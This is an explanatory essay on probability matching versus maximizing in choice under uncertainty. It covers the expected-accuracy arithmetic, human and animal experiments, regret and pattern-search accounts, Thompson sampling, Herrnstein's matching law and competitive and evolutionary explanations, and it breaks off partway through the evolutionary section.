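# Probability matching versus maximizing, and when matching is rational

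## What probability matching is and why it is usually called a mistake

In probability matching, a person or animal chooses each option about as often as that option is correct or rewarded. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, usually with a simple task. An experimenter turns over cards one at a time, 70% of them blue and 30% red in random order, and the participant guesses each card's colour before seeing it. A participant who matches guesses blue on about 70% of the trials and red on the rest. *Maximizing* means always choosing the option most likely to pay off, which in this task is blue. Many people do something in between, such as guessing blue on 80% or 90% of the trials, which is called *over-matching*.

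These terms describe what people do, whatever they are thinking, so someone can match without knowing the odds. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, give the example of a player who repeats a guess after a win and switches after a loss. Each guess is then the same as the previous card, so the guesses occur in the same proportions as the cards.

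What the player sees after choosing also matters. With *full feedback*, the player learns after each trial what every option would have paid. The card task gives full feedback, since a red card shows that red would have won and blue would have lost, whichever the player guessed. In a *bandit task*, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, the player sees only the reward of the chosen option and must play the other machine to learn about it. The player therefore has a reason to try the option that looks worse. Full feedback removes that reason, as Feher da Silva and colleagues note, because the player can find the best option while betting on whichever has done best so far. A small change can turn one kind of task into the other. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* that with three options and only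 "right" or "wrong" after each guess, a wrong guess leaves the player unsure which of the other two was correct.

### What matching costs

Write p for the probability of the commoner outcome and f for the share of trials on which the participant guesses it. Nothing the participant can see gives any hint of the next card, so guess and card are independent, and a guess can be right in two ways. Either the participant guesses the commoner colour and it comes up, with probability fp, or the participant guesses the rarer colour and that comes up, with probability (1 − f)(1 − p). Expected accuracy is the sum:

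accuracy = fp + (1 − f)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)f

This is a straight line in f. When p is above one half, the slope, 2p − 1, is positive, so accuracy is highest at f = 1. With p = 0.7, switching ten guesses in every hundred from red to blue adds four correct answers on average, and the gain is the same all along the line, including at f = 0.7. Flipping a coin gives an accuracy of 0.50, matching gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and maximizing gives 0.70.

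Matching lowers expected accuracy from p to p² + (1 − p)², a loss of (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is 12 percentage points at p = 0.7, peaks at 12.5 points at p = 0.75, and falls to 8 points at p = 0.9. In a two-option task, matching therefore loses at most one correct guess in every eight trials on average, which may help explain why people keep doing it after practice.

The argument also holds with more than two colours. The expected payoff of a random mix of actions is a weighted average of their expected payoffs, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So if the outcomes do not depend on the choice, a mix can never beat the best action it contains, though it can equal it when several actions are equally good.

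In the card task, guessing blue every time gives the best chance of getting all ten cards right, even though a typical run contains about three reds. All-blue is the most likely single sequence, with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, against 0.2% for any particular sequence with three reds. Maximizing also suits a player who cares about more than the average, such as the chance of an unusually high score. If the draws are independent, it gives a better chance than matching of reaching any given score, because it gives a better chance of being right on each card.

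A fixed pack is a partial exception. Suppose it holds exactly seven blue cards and three red, and the player must make all ten guesses in advance and wants at least eight right. Guessing blue every time always scores seven, so it cannot reach the target. Matching, with three red guesses, has about an 18% chance of success, but guessing red only once is better, with a 30% chance.

The calculation also gives every correct guess the same value. According to *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention*, people in choice experiments report that a correct response is more rewarding when they choose the option less likely to be correct. This preference could justify guessing red, but only if a correct red guess were worth more than seven thirds as much as a correct blue one, and then the best plan would be to guess red every time.

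### The case that it is an error

Standard decision theory rarely justifies acting at random. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2021) describes a persuasive Bayesian argument, which starts from the chooser's own probabilities and preferences, that randomizing is legitimate essentially only to break ties. Guessing a 70/30 card is not a tie, because one guess is more likely to be right.

The economist Kenneth Arrow saw matching as a problem for economics. In "Utilities, Attitudes, Choices: A Review Note" (*Econometrica*, 1958, p. 14), he wrote that the task is "essentially of an economic nature", since the participant is trying to win as much as possible on average. But people do not arrive at the best way of choosing "at any point, even in a limit". Both remarks are quoted in *Probability matching*, an introduction to the subject on the blog Natural Rationality. Economists can accept that people learn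 slowly, but it is harder to fit into a theory of rational choice a person who would still fall short of the best choice after endless practice on a problem this easy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, says in *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008) that the card experiment illustrates "the most important idea in all of rationality". The essay takes its facts from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, which reports work by Amos Tversky (the essay cites a 1966 paper by Tversky and Ward Edwards). Participants earned a nickel for each correct prediction over a thousand trials, and they predicted the more common event 76% of the time. If that event occurred 70% of the time, as in Dawes's card example, they predicted it slightly more often than matching would require. They could then expect to be right on 60.4% of trials and earn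 about $30, compared with $35 for predicting that event every time.

Dawes thought the participants matched because they could not accept that they were unable to predict the sequence. Yudkowsky replies that this does not excuse the bets. A player who suspects a pattern can privately predict that the next card will be red, bet on blue anyway, and see whether red comes up. If the private predictions start coming true, the player can switch to betting on them. Until then, each bet on red lowers the player's expected winnings without providing any extra information. This reply is strong, but it depends on full feedback, where the player sees the outcome whichever color they bet on. In a bandit task, a bet on blue would not reveal red's payoff, so the player would have to bet on red to test the idea.

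Yudkowsky's guess about the cause is simpler than Dawes's, and it can be tested. He suspects that people see a mix of mostly blue cards, assume the best set of bets must be a similar mix, and never think of betting on blue every time.

### Why people match when they know the odds

In the cleanest tests, participants have nothing to learn. The experimenter shows them a ten-sided die with seven green sides and three red ones, and pays a fixed sum for each correct prediction. Many participants still match, even though they know the odds before the first roll and have no reason to expect them to change.

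Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, trace probability matching to a quick intuition. When people are asked to bet on several rolls, they effortlessly form an expectation of the outcomes, such as green on three of the next four rolls when green has a 75% chance. This expectation is useful for many purposes, but people then substitute it for an answer to the harder question of how many times to bet on green.

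If people fail to maximize because the strategy does not come to mind, then mentioning it should help. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Probability matching in risky choice* with 123 students, who predicted 50 rolls of a real die for ten cents a correct guess. Before starting, some of them read descriptions of two strategies, predicting green on all ten rolls or green on seven and red on three, and said which would win more money. Only 64% chose green on all ten. The hint modestly raised the number of green predictions, from 7.9 to 8.3 in every ten. Even those who had just named maximizing as the better strategy predicted green only 8.6 to 8.8 times in ten.

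A second experiment, with another 100 students, ran for 300 rolls of a simulated die. The hint helped over the first 50 rolls, but its effect had faded by the last 50. Seeing the result of each roll made no detectable difference at first, but by the end the participants who saw results were choosing the more common colour 87% of the time, against 78% for those who did not. This is surprising because the results told them nothing new about the die. Newell and colleagues suggest that feedback gradually reduces misconceptions about the task and reinforces the better choice. With only two cents at stake per guess, a pure matcher could expect to earn just 72 cents less than a maximizer over the whole session.

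Another group of researchers asked whether people who match know how much they lose by it. In three preregistered online experiments, participants read about a contestant called Pat, who would look for quarters under ten pairs of cups, each pair with one green and one purple. A spinner with seven green sections and three purple ones determined where each quarter went. Participants said where Pat should look, then estimated how many quarters people would find on average by choosing green seven times, green ten times, or each colour five times. The true averages are 5.8, 7 and 5.

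In the first experiment, 43% of the 226 participants matched, which the researchers defined as choosing green six to eight times, and 45% maximized, choosing it nine or ten times. The matchers expected to earn 5.9 quarters from matching and 6.0 from maximizing. Their estimate for matching was nearly right, but their estimate for maximizing was 25 cents too low. The maximizers expected 5.2 quarters from matching and 6.9 from maximizing. Among the maximizers, 76% ranked the three strategies correctly, compared with 31% of the matchers. The researchers call this failing "statistical naïveté". On their account, matchers may well have thought of choosing green every time, but they see no advantage in it.

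The share of maximizers in that experiment is probably too high. Participants answered by clicking a cup in each pair, and clicking straight down one side took the least effort. When the researchers had another 228 people type in two numbers instead, 62% matched and only 19% maximized, while the estimates hardly changed.

The third experiment, with 453 people, checked whether people adjust their estimates to fit choices they have already made. Half the participants estimated the payoffs before choosing, and their estimates did not differ reliably from those of the people who chose first. Seeing the strategies beforehand led more people to maximize, though matching was still the most common choice. The other half chose for Pat, estimated the payoffs, and then chose again for a new contestant. Among those who had matched for Pat, the ones who ranked the payoffs correctly were more likely to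 switch to maximizing than the ones who did not, but most of them kept matching.

None of the explanations so far easily accounts for that last result. These people had seen the all-green plan and had just said that it would win more, so they did not act as they did because they hadn't thought of it or didn't see its value. Having none of their own money at stake may partly explain their behavior. But Newell and colleagues found the same gap between endorsing a strategy and following it among students playing for cash.

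### How common it is

Newell and colleagues report that matching has appeared in "hundreds of experiments". It occurs even without a long series of trials. Rubinstein (2002) asked two undergraduate classes to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes, all at once, with four colours to choose from. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other named the most likely colour five times, and about 30% of the students spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the odds. People also match when real money is at stake. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, paid people to guess the outcomes of a lottery with two possible outcomes and found strong evidence of matching. They also call matching the "matching law", a name that properly belongs to a different regularity in animal behaviour.

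It is less clear how far all this amounts to one robust phenomenon. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, surveyed the experiments on repeated two-way choice and found disagreement about what the term means and whether the data are sound. One problem is that averages can hide how individuals choose. A group that chooses blue 70% of the time may consist of matchers, or of four maximizers for every six people who are guessing at random.

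The most direct challenge to Arrow's "even in a limit" comes from Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*. They suspected that earlier participants had lacked the motive or the opportunity to do better, so they ran three experiments with large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive training. In each experiment a large proportion of participants ended up maximizing, and all three conditions contributed. Shanks and colleagues read this as support for rational choice theory. The results show that matching is not a fixed limit on what people can learn. They give weaker support to the theory as a description of ordinary behaviour, because people needed a lot of help with a problem that is about as simple as a choice under uncertainty can be.

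Saldana and colleagues go further and deny that matching is the default. They had people choose between shapes on a screen for small payments. One shape paid off on 70% of trials, and the remaining 30% went to a single other shape or was split evenly between two others. They classified each person by their last 60 choices and counted anyone who chose the best shape at least 94% of the time as a maximizer.

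| Task | Maximizing | Over-matching | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, 240 trials | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Two options, 480 trials | 13 of 39 | 8 of 39 | 18 of 39 |
| Three options, 240 trials | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Three options, 480 trials | 26 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 7 of 39 |

Most people maximized and almost nobody matched when there were three options, but only a quarter to a third maximized when there were two, and doubling the number of trials barely changed that result. So the results support the title's claim well for the harder three-option task but much less well for the easy two-option task, which most of the literature studies.

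The same team gave the task to Guinea baboons, with dry wheat pellets as the reward. All the baboons came to maximize, with two options and with three. They had far more practice than the people did, 2,400 trials in each condition, and their early choices looked rather like matching. But they had switched to maximizing by the second block of 240 trials, when most of the people with two options had not. When a wrong choice led straight to a second chance at the same pellet, only 2 of 13 baboons were still maximizing at the end, and most kept touching the same part of the screen. The equivalent change made no difference to the people.

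Saldana and colleagues cite older experiments in which monkeys and rats tended to maximize while pigeons, fish and cockroaches matched, and others in which young children matched less than adults. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that matching comes from limited cognitive ability. Saldana and colleagues suggest that maximizing is the less demanding strategy, and that adults match in the two-option task because they are looking for a pattern. Adults give up this search sooner, on their account, when a third option makes it harder.

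## Matching as a response to doubt about how outcomes are produced

The case against matching depends on the cards being random and the share of blue staying fixed. Experimenters know that both are true but often don't tell the participants, who may reasonably wonder whether the cards follow a pattern or whether red will become more common later. This kind of doubt is called *model uncertainty*, and several defences of matching start from it.

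### Minimizing regret

In the 1950s the psychologist William Estes built a model of learning that ends in matching without any reasoning about odds. Write f, as before, for the chance of guessing blue. Each blue card moves f a fixed fraction θ of the way towards 1, and each red card moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. With θ = 0.1 and f = 0.5, a blue card raises f to 0.55 and a red card lowers it to 0.45. If blue comes up with probability p, the average value of f after the next card is

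new f = (1 − θ)f + θp

which stops changing when f = p. The learner ends up matching whether or not it pays.

In "A Comparison of Game Theory and Learning Theory" (1956), Herbert Simon showed that one kind of rational chooser would also arrive at Estes's formula. This chooser knows neither the odds nor whether they will stay the same, and so tries to minimize the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, a goal called *minimax regret*, rather than maximize average winnings.

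The algebra is short. Suppose that missing a blue card, by guessing red, brings regret a, and that missing a red card brings regret b. If the next card is blue, the expected regret is (1 − f)a, and if it is red, the expected regret is fb. Raising f lowers one of these and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

(1 − f)a = fb, which gives f = a/(a + b)

This result does not depend on the share of blue cards. If missing a blue card is as bad as missing a red one, the answer is to guess blue half the time, whatever the pack. The answer equals p only if the ratio of a to b is p to 1 − p. With 70% blue cards, missing a blue card would have to be 7/3 times as bad as missing a red one.

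Estes's formula contains such weights. In its general form, for two options with separate reward rates r₁ and r₂, the share of choices going to option 1 is (1 − r₂)/((1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂)). Minimax regret gives the same answer if a failed choice brings regret equal to that option's failure rate. In the card task, a failed blue guess then counts 0.3 and a failed red guess 0.7, so f is 0.7. The regrets therefore have to depend on the odds, which is hard to reconcile with Simon's premise that the chooser does not know the odds. A chooser could estimate them from past cards, but would then also know which colour is more common.

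If a fraction p of the cards are blue and a chooser guesses blue on a fraction f of trials, the chooser wrongly guesses blue on f(1 − p) of trials and wrongly guesses red on (1 − f)p of them. Matching makes the two mistakes equally common, at 21% each in the 70/30 task, while maximizing produces 30% of one and none of the other. Matching therefore reduces the more common mistake from 30% to 21% of trials, but it raises the total from 30% to 42%, and it is hard to see why anyone paid for each correct guess would want that.

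Doubt about the odds themselves does not lead to matching either. Suppose a player knows only that between 40% and 90% of the cards are blue, guesses blue a fraction f of the time, and measures regret against the better of the two fixed guesses. The regret is 0.8(1 − f) if 90% of the cards are blue and 0.2f if 40% are, so f = 0.8 minimizes the largest possible regret. But if the player knows that the share is between 50% and 90%, guessing blue every time leaves no regret. Even a minimax chooser should therefore maximize once they know which colour is more common, whatever the exact share.

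A chooser who is willing to put rough probabilities on the possible models does not need to choose between guesses at random. Say there is a 90% chance that the cards are random and 70% blue, and a 10% chance that they follow a pattern in which the next card must be red. The overall chance of blue is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so blue is still the better guess. Red becomes better only if the probability of the pattern is above 2/7, or about 29%. Doubt can therefore justify guessing red on a particular trial, and a player whose view of the next card keeps changing may guess red quite often, but doubt cannot justify picking at random between a better guess and a worse one. Minimax reasoning comes from game theory, where an opponent may take advantage of a predictable player, but guesses have no effect on the order of a shuffled pack.

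### Searching for patterns

If the outcomes followed a real pattern, always guessing the more common one would no longer be the best strategy. Feher da Silva and colleagues give the example of the repeating sequence 001010001100. Someone who remembers the last five outcomes has enough information to predict every next one, and would correctly predict 0 on eight of every twelve trials, as often as it occurs. Anyone who predicts from a correct theory of a pattern matches in this way, and a player who bets on one theory after another may come close to matching while still looking for the pattern. The mathematician Merrill Flood argued in the 1950s that a player who always makes the same guess has no way to discover a pattern.

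Some matchers seem to be looking for a pattern in the outcomes. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) gave people a prediction task in two halves, a design described in Koehler and James's (2014) review *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*. The outcomes in the first half were random, and the researchers used that half to sort participants into matchers and maximizers. In the second half the outcomes followed a pattern, and the matchers were significantly more likely to find and use it.

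But Gaissmaier and Schooler also found that some matchers, rather than searching for a pattern, were using *win-stay, lose-shift*, which in a two-option task means copying the last outcome. In one of the two experiments, these matchers had low working memory capacity. Two people who guess blue equally often can therefore be using different strategies, and only the one searching for a pattern has much chance of finding one.

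*Cognitive limitation or sophistication?* (Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu, 2023) reports a similar link across several choice tasks. People who matched when there was no pattern tended to be better at identifying one when there was. The study found no credible association between matching and intelligence, memory capacity or thinking style. This conflicts with older results reviewed by Koehler and James, in which maximizers scored higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and on a test of people's readiness to question their first answer. The type of task may explain part of the difference. In the study that measured this readiness, participants knew the odds from the start, so they had little to search for and matching was more likely to be a mistake.

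Whether it is worth matching to search for a pattern depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the outcomes in a 70/30 task follow a perfectly predictable pattern, and that 100 trials of matching are certain to reveal it if it exists. At one point per correct guess, matching scores 12 points fewer than maximizing over those trials, on average. Finding the pattern raises accuracy from 70% to 100%, a gain of 0.3 points on each later trial, but with only a 10% chance of success the expected gain is 0.03 points. It takes 400 further trials to make up the 12 points, so the search raises the expected total score only if the game lasts more than 500 trials.

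That calculation favors matching, because it assumes that a maximizer would never notice the pattern. Yudkowsky's reply to Dawes applies here, since a player with full feedback can test a theory without betting on it. Koehler and James make the same point and add that making the same guess every time leaves more attention for looking for a pattern. If a maximizer who kept watching would find the pattern half as often as a matcher, the break-even point would move from 500 trials to 900. If the maximizer would find it just as often, matching would never come out ahead. Flood's argument fails for the same reason, since a player who always makes the same guess still sees every outcome.

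People can maximize and still look for patterns, but in practice those who settle on maximizing may stop looking. Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, in *Maximizing as satisficing* (2020), adapted the two-part task for 81 people working alone and 27 groups of three. Each part had 288 trials, and in the patterned part a sequence of 12 outcomes repeated 24 times. The groups did as well as the best individuals in the random part, but no better than the average individual in the patterned part. In recordings of the group discussions, missing the pattern was associated with accepting maximizing as good enough. One participant said there might have been a pattern spanning fifty outcomes, but that the group could never have worked it out.

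None of these results shows that searching for patterns causes people to match. Koehler and James point out that people may instead decide to match first and then look for a good order in which to place their guesses. They had already tested the causal claim in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* by removing the chance to find or use a pattern. They told 120 students about 40 random draws from a bag of marbles, 30 green and 10 red. Half the students watched the draws one by one, and the other half learned only the totals. The students then bet on 20 more draws at 50 cents per correct guess. Some guessed one draw at a time, while others stated only how many times they would guess each colour, which gave them no way to follow a pattern.

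Matching was just as common without access to patterns as with it. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 made predictions that exactly matched their own estimates of the share of green, and only 14 maximized. When the researchers later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 matchers ranked maximizing as earning more, while only one of the maximizers ranked matching higher. A second study with 123 students and imaginary money gave similar results, with 15 of 46 matchers ranking maximizing higher. In that study, 24 of the 46 matchers came from the group that had seen and given only totals, which made a search for patterns impossible.

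So much of matching has nothing to do with patterns. Many of these students also recognized that their choice was inferior when they saw the alternative, which would be less likely if they had a considered reason for matching. The others may have misjudged how much maximizing earns, as many matchers did in the experiments on statistical naïveté.

Searching for patterns makes more sense in long sequences with an unexplained source, so these may still differ from bags of marbles. The evidence from such sequences is mixed. Koehler and James cite experiments in which people maximized more when the researchers stressed that the outcomes were random, or made the outcomes alternate more often so that they looked more random. Giving people a second mental task also reduced matching in one experiment, as expected if matching comes from an effortful search, but a later experiment found no such effect.

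Ellerby and Tunney (2017), in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, tried to change the belief directly (*apophenia* is the tendency to see patterns in unconnected events). Their 120 participants predicted over 420 trials whether a blue or a yellow bulb would light up, and earned two pence per correct guess. One colour came up 70% of the time. Half the participants read beforehand that the sequence contained no patterns and that their choices could not affect it. These instructions made no detectable difference to how often they chose the more common colour. Telling people the 70/30 odds increased maximizing, and the effect lasted into the final third of the task, when the others had had ample time to learn the odds themselves.

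In a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the researchers hid the individual outcomes and reported only the number of correct guesses after every ten trials. Hiding the outcomes did not change people's choices either. Ellerby and Tunney suggest that people can make up a pattern as easily as they can mistakenly see one in a sequence they have been shown.

Neither experiment changed how strongly people believed in a pattern, so neither can show what would happen if people really stopped believing in one. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement that there had been a pattern, average ratings were 2.0 to 2.6 with the ordinary instructions, about 2.3 when people had read that there was no pattern, and 2.3 to 2.7 when the outcomes were hidden. Because the ratings were low from the start, the experiments do count against the idea that most matchers firmly believe in a pattern.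 People who had read that there was no pattern also ordered their guesses slightly differently, making slightly fewer of the choices that win-stay, lose-shift would predict, but their overall share of guesses for the more common colour stayed the same.

### Exploring and keeping up with change

Choosing an option can also be a way to learn about it. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* reports psychologist C. R. Gallistel's suggestion that matching is a "hard-wired" policy, useful in a changing world because it keeps a chooser sampling every option. Saldana and colleagues add that fixed odds are rare in real life, so people in the laboratory may be misapplying a response that usually works well.

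In a bandit task, some sampling of this kind is essential. A well-known method for deciding how much is *Thompson sampling*, which the statistician William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. With two slot machines it works as follows:

1. For each machine, consider every payout rate it might have, and how plausible each rate is given the results so far.
2. Draw one rate at random for each machine, with more plausible rates more likely to come up.
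3. Play the machine with the higher draw.
4. Use the result to revise the plausible rates for that machine, and start again.

The chance that machine A gets the higher draw is the current probability that A is the better machine. If every rate is equally plausible at first, that probability is 50%. After one win on A and one loss on B, it is 83%. After ten plays of each, with seven wins on A and three on B, it is 96%, whereas a player matching the observed rewards would choose A only 70% of the time.

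Researchers sometimes call Thompson sampling "probability matching", which can be confusing because it chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, whereas a matcher in the card task chooses each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded. If the payout rates are fixed and different, the probability assigned to the better machine approaches 100% as evidence accumulates, and the method ends up maximizing. If the rates can change, some doubt always remains, so the method should keep sampling both machines, each with the probability that it is currently the better one.

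The card task gives full feedback, so players don't need such sampling. Even if a player used Thompson sampling there, their guesses would soon stop looking like matching. After seven blue cards and three red ones, they would guess blue with a probability of 89%, and after 70 blue and 30 red, more than 99.9%.

A player who suspects that the odds are changing has a reason to give recent cards more weight, even with full feedback. Suppose blue makes up 70% of the first hundred cards but only 30% of the next hundred. Someone who always guesses the colour that has been more common since the start gets about 70 right in the first hundred and about 30 in the second, because blue leads by 40 cards after the first hundred and the other colour needs the whole second hundred to catch up. Someone who guesses the colour of the last card gets about 58 right in each hundred, or 116 in total, compared with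 100. Guessing the more common colour among the last three cards gets about 122 right in total.

Copying the last card produces exact matching while the odds are steady, and the three-card rule produces over-matching, with 78% of guesses going to the more common colour. Neither rule involves randomness. This is the strongest argument for matching under model uncertainty, because each guess could be the player's best estimate of the next card. If the odds never change, though, the three-card player gets about 61% right, compared with 70% for always guessing the more common colour. After a long run of steady odds, that player should start looking further back.

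Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much each of these tendencies contributes. They had 84 young adults predict over 300 trials whether a ball would appear on the left or the right of a screen, with one side coming up 70% of the time. In the last hundred trials, participants chose that side 77% of the time on average. The researchers then fitted a computer model in which a learner keeps a score for each guess, adds a point whenever that guess would have been right, and lets old points fade. A learner who searches for patterns keeps separate scores for each recent history, such as "left, then right". If D is the lead of one guess over the other, the model sets the chance of choosing it at

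1/(1 + e^(−sD))

where s is the learner's sensitivity to the lead. At s = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as s grows the learner nearly always takes the leading option.

Fading scores limit the size of the lead. If a learner without pattern search keeps 95% of each score from one trial to the next, the more common side's average lead levels off at 0.4/0.05, or eight points. With this lead and the median estimated sensitivity of 0.23, the learner has only about an 86% chance of choosing that side, however long the task goes on.

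By this analysis, 85% of participants searched for patterns, usually simple ones that depended on one or two earlier outcomes, but the search only slightly reduced how often they chose the more common side. The fitted model predicted that people would choose that side 76% of the time in the last hundred trials. Removing pattern search from the simulation raised that figure to 82%, removing the extra weight on recent outcomes raised it to 89%, and removing exploration raised it to 94%. Feher da Silva and colleagues conclude that people match because they are unsure how the outcomes arise, which leads them to explore and to treat the odds as if they could change.

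The large figure for exploration needs careful interpretation. The model treats exploration as random choice, and the researchers say they use the word for whatever pattern search, recency and forgetting do not explain. Someone who guesses "right" three times in ten because that seems like the proper number would therefore count as an explorer. The researchers also did not manipulate any of the tendencies they measured, so the percentages describe what happens in simulations. Their estimate for recency rests on a more specific mechanism and is consistent with a belief that the odds may change.

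The students in the marble experiment in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* placed their 20 bets without seeing any results along the way, so they had nothing to explore and no recent outcomes to follow. Matching was still more than three times as common as maximizing, which neither tendency can explain.

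## Matching when rivals, food supplies or survival depend on the choice

In the card task, a guess does not affect later cards or anyone else's winnings, but many choices outside the laboratory change what is available later or to others. A patch of food can recover while an animal is away, and a crowded patch feeds each animal less. When an option yields more the less often it is chosen, dividing choices among the options can make sense, and sometimes the best division matches a probability exactly.

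### The matching law

In *Relative and absolute strength of response as a function of frequency* (1961), the Harvard psychologist R. J. Herrnstein described an experiment in which three hungry pigeons could peck either of two keys for grain. Each key ran on a *variable-interval schedule*, in which a timer makes a reward available after an irregular wait, and the reward then stays available until the next peck on that key. Together the keys offered about 40 rewards an hour, and Herrnstein varied how the rewards were divided between them. In one condition, food became available every 1.8 minutes on average at one key and every 9 minutes at the other.

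After weeks of daily practice, each bird's share of pecks on a key came within about 8 percentage points of the share of its rewards that came from that key. Writing B for the number of pecks and R for the number of rewards obtained, Herrnstein's *matching law* is

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

The procedure did not force this result. Herrnstein (2008) points out in *Sobre a lei do efeito*, the Portuguese translation of a 1970 paper, that if every peck produced food, each key's share of the pecks would have to equal its share of the food. But these pigeons pecked about 100 times per reward. When the keys gave equal amounts of food, a bird could have put anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks on one of them. The result depended on a short penalty for switching, since no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys. Without the penalty, two birds that got about two thirds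 of their food from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks.

On these schedules, the longer an option is left alone, the more likely it is to provide food at the next visit. If food becomes available at random every nine minutes on average, the chance that some is waiting is about 2% after ten seconds away and 43% after five minutes. A bird that pecked only the richer key in the example would get about 33 rewards an hour, while one that regularly checked both could get nearly 40.

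The exact split matters much less. Suppose there is no switching penalty and a bird pecks once a second, picking a key at random each time. It would collect the same amount of food, to within 1%, whether it gave the richer key half its pecks or the five sixths required for matching. The bird therefore has good reason to visit both keys but little reason to match. Herrnstein suggested that pigeons peck each key at a rate proportional to the food it yields, without comparing the two, so his account does not assume that they work out the best split.

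The matching law is different from probability matching. Suppose each option pays with a fixed probability, p₁ or p₂, however often the animal chooses it. Then R₁ = p₁B₁ and R₂ = p₂B₂, and the law becomes

B₁/B₂ = (p₁/p₂) × (B₁/B₂)

This holds only if p₁ = p₂ or the animal chooses the same option every time. For example, someone who matches probabilities of 70% and 30% over 100 choices can expect 49 rewards from the first option and 9 from the second. That is 84% of the rewards from 70% of the choices, so a probability matcher breaks the matching law. A maximizer satisfies it, but so does someone who always picks the worse option, which makes the law a poor guide to choosing well.

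Animals respond differently to the two kinds of schedule. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys choosing between two identical doses of cocaine, one of which they received only half or a quarter of the times they completed the work for it. The monkeys consistently chose the more reliable option. When both options ran on variable-interval schedules, animals divided their responses much as the matching law predicts.

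The fit is usually a little looser than in Herrnstein's data. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a more general version, B₁/B₂ = b(R₁/R₂)ᵃ, where *b* measures any bias towards one option and *a* measures sensitivity to the rewards. In animals, *a* is about 0.8. Without bias, an animal that gets 70% of its rewards from one option would then give it 66% of its responses. But with fixed payoff probabilities of 70% and 30%, an animal that followed this equation and used both options would choose the better one about 97% of the time, which is close to maximizing.

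Lo and colleagues call probability matching the "matching law", as do Brennan and Lo (2011) in *The Origin of Behavior*. Using the same name for probability matching and the animal findings can make those findings look like evidence of a widespread mistake. A pigeon that divides its pecks on a variable-interval schedule may lose almost nothing, but a person who matches in the card task loses much more.

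### Rivals for the same reward

Suppose 100 animals feed at two sites, where food arrives at 70 items a minute and 30 items a minute. If they all crowd into the richer site, each gets 0.7 items a minute, and the first to leave gets 30. With 80 animals at the richer site and 20 at the poorer one, each gets about 0.9 items a minute at the richer site and 1.5 at the poorer one, so an animal at the richer site can still get more by moving. This stops being true when the animals have split 70/30 and each gets one item a minute. Ecologists call this split the *ideal free distribution*, "ideal" because the animals know where they would do best and "free" because they can go there unhindered.

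The same reasoning applies when the food's location is random. Suppose one lump arrives each minute, at the first site with probability 0.7 and at the second with probability 0.3, and the animals at that site share it equally. If 99 animals always go to the first site, the hundredth can expect 0.007 of a lump per minute by joining them and 0.3 by going to the second site alone, so always choosing the likelier site is a poor strategy when everyone else does it too.

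The group in this example matches even if none of its members do. Seventy animals could stay at the richer site permanently, or all of them could spend 70% of their time there. Once the numbers are in balance, an animal does equally well at either site and gains nothing by randomizing.

Matching can also be worthwhile against a single rival who copies the player. In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) had people choose repeatedly between two options while competing against a computerized opponent. Matching was the best strategy in the condition where the opponent tended to imitate the participant's choices, while maximizing was best in the condition where the opponent's choices did not depend on the participant's.

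A simple game shows how imitation can have this effect. Suppose a correct guess about a card earns one point, but two players who are both correct split the point. The rival guesses blue with the same probability f as the player. If p is the probability of a blue card, the player's expected score is

pf(1 − f/2) + (1 − p)(1 − f)(1 − (1 − f)/2)

The slope of this curve is p − f, so the score is highest when f = p. With 70% blue cards, matching earns 0.395 points per card and maximizing earns 0.35, because a maximizer has to share every win. If the rival flips a coin instead, maximizing earns 0.525 and matching earns 0.435.

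In both of Schulze and colleagues' experiments, people ended up using the best strategy for the opponent they faced, whether or not they knew the odds. Their choices were best described by learning models in which players learn to avoid the competitor. So people can match for a good reason, and can also learn to maximize when a rival gives them no reason to match. This counts against the idea that people match in solitary tasks out of a fixed habit left by competition.

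In game theory, another reason to vary one's choices is to stop an opponent from predicting them. A player using a *mixed strategy* picks among actions at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. Each should show heads half the time, at random, because an opponent could exploit any other mix.

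The best mix depends on the payoffs, however, and need not equal the probability of any outcome. Suppose one player hides a coin on the left or the right and the other looks in one place. The seeker wins $1 for finding it on either side, but the hider loses $3 if the seeker finds it on the left and $1 if the seeker finds it on the right. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy. The hider must use each side half the time, or the seeker would always look on the more common side. The seeker must look left only a quarter of the time, even though the coin is there half the time, so that the hider expects to lose 75 cents on either side.

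### When a whole lineage shares the risk

Brennan and Lo offer an evolutionary explanation for probability matching. In their model, each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between actions a and b. In 60% of generations, a produces three offspring and b produces none. In the other 40%, the reverse is true. Everyone who makes the same choice gets the same outcome, as when a flood destroys every nest on low ground and spares every nest on high ground. Offspring inherit their parent's probability of choosing a.

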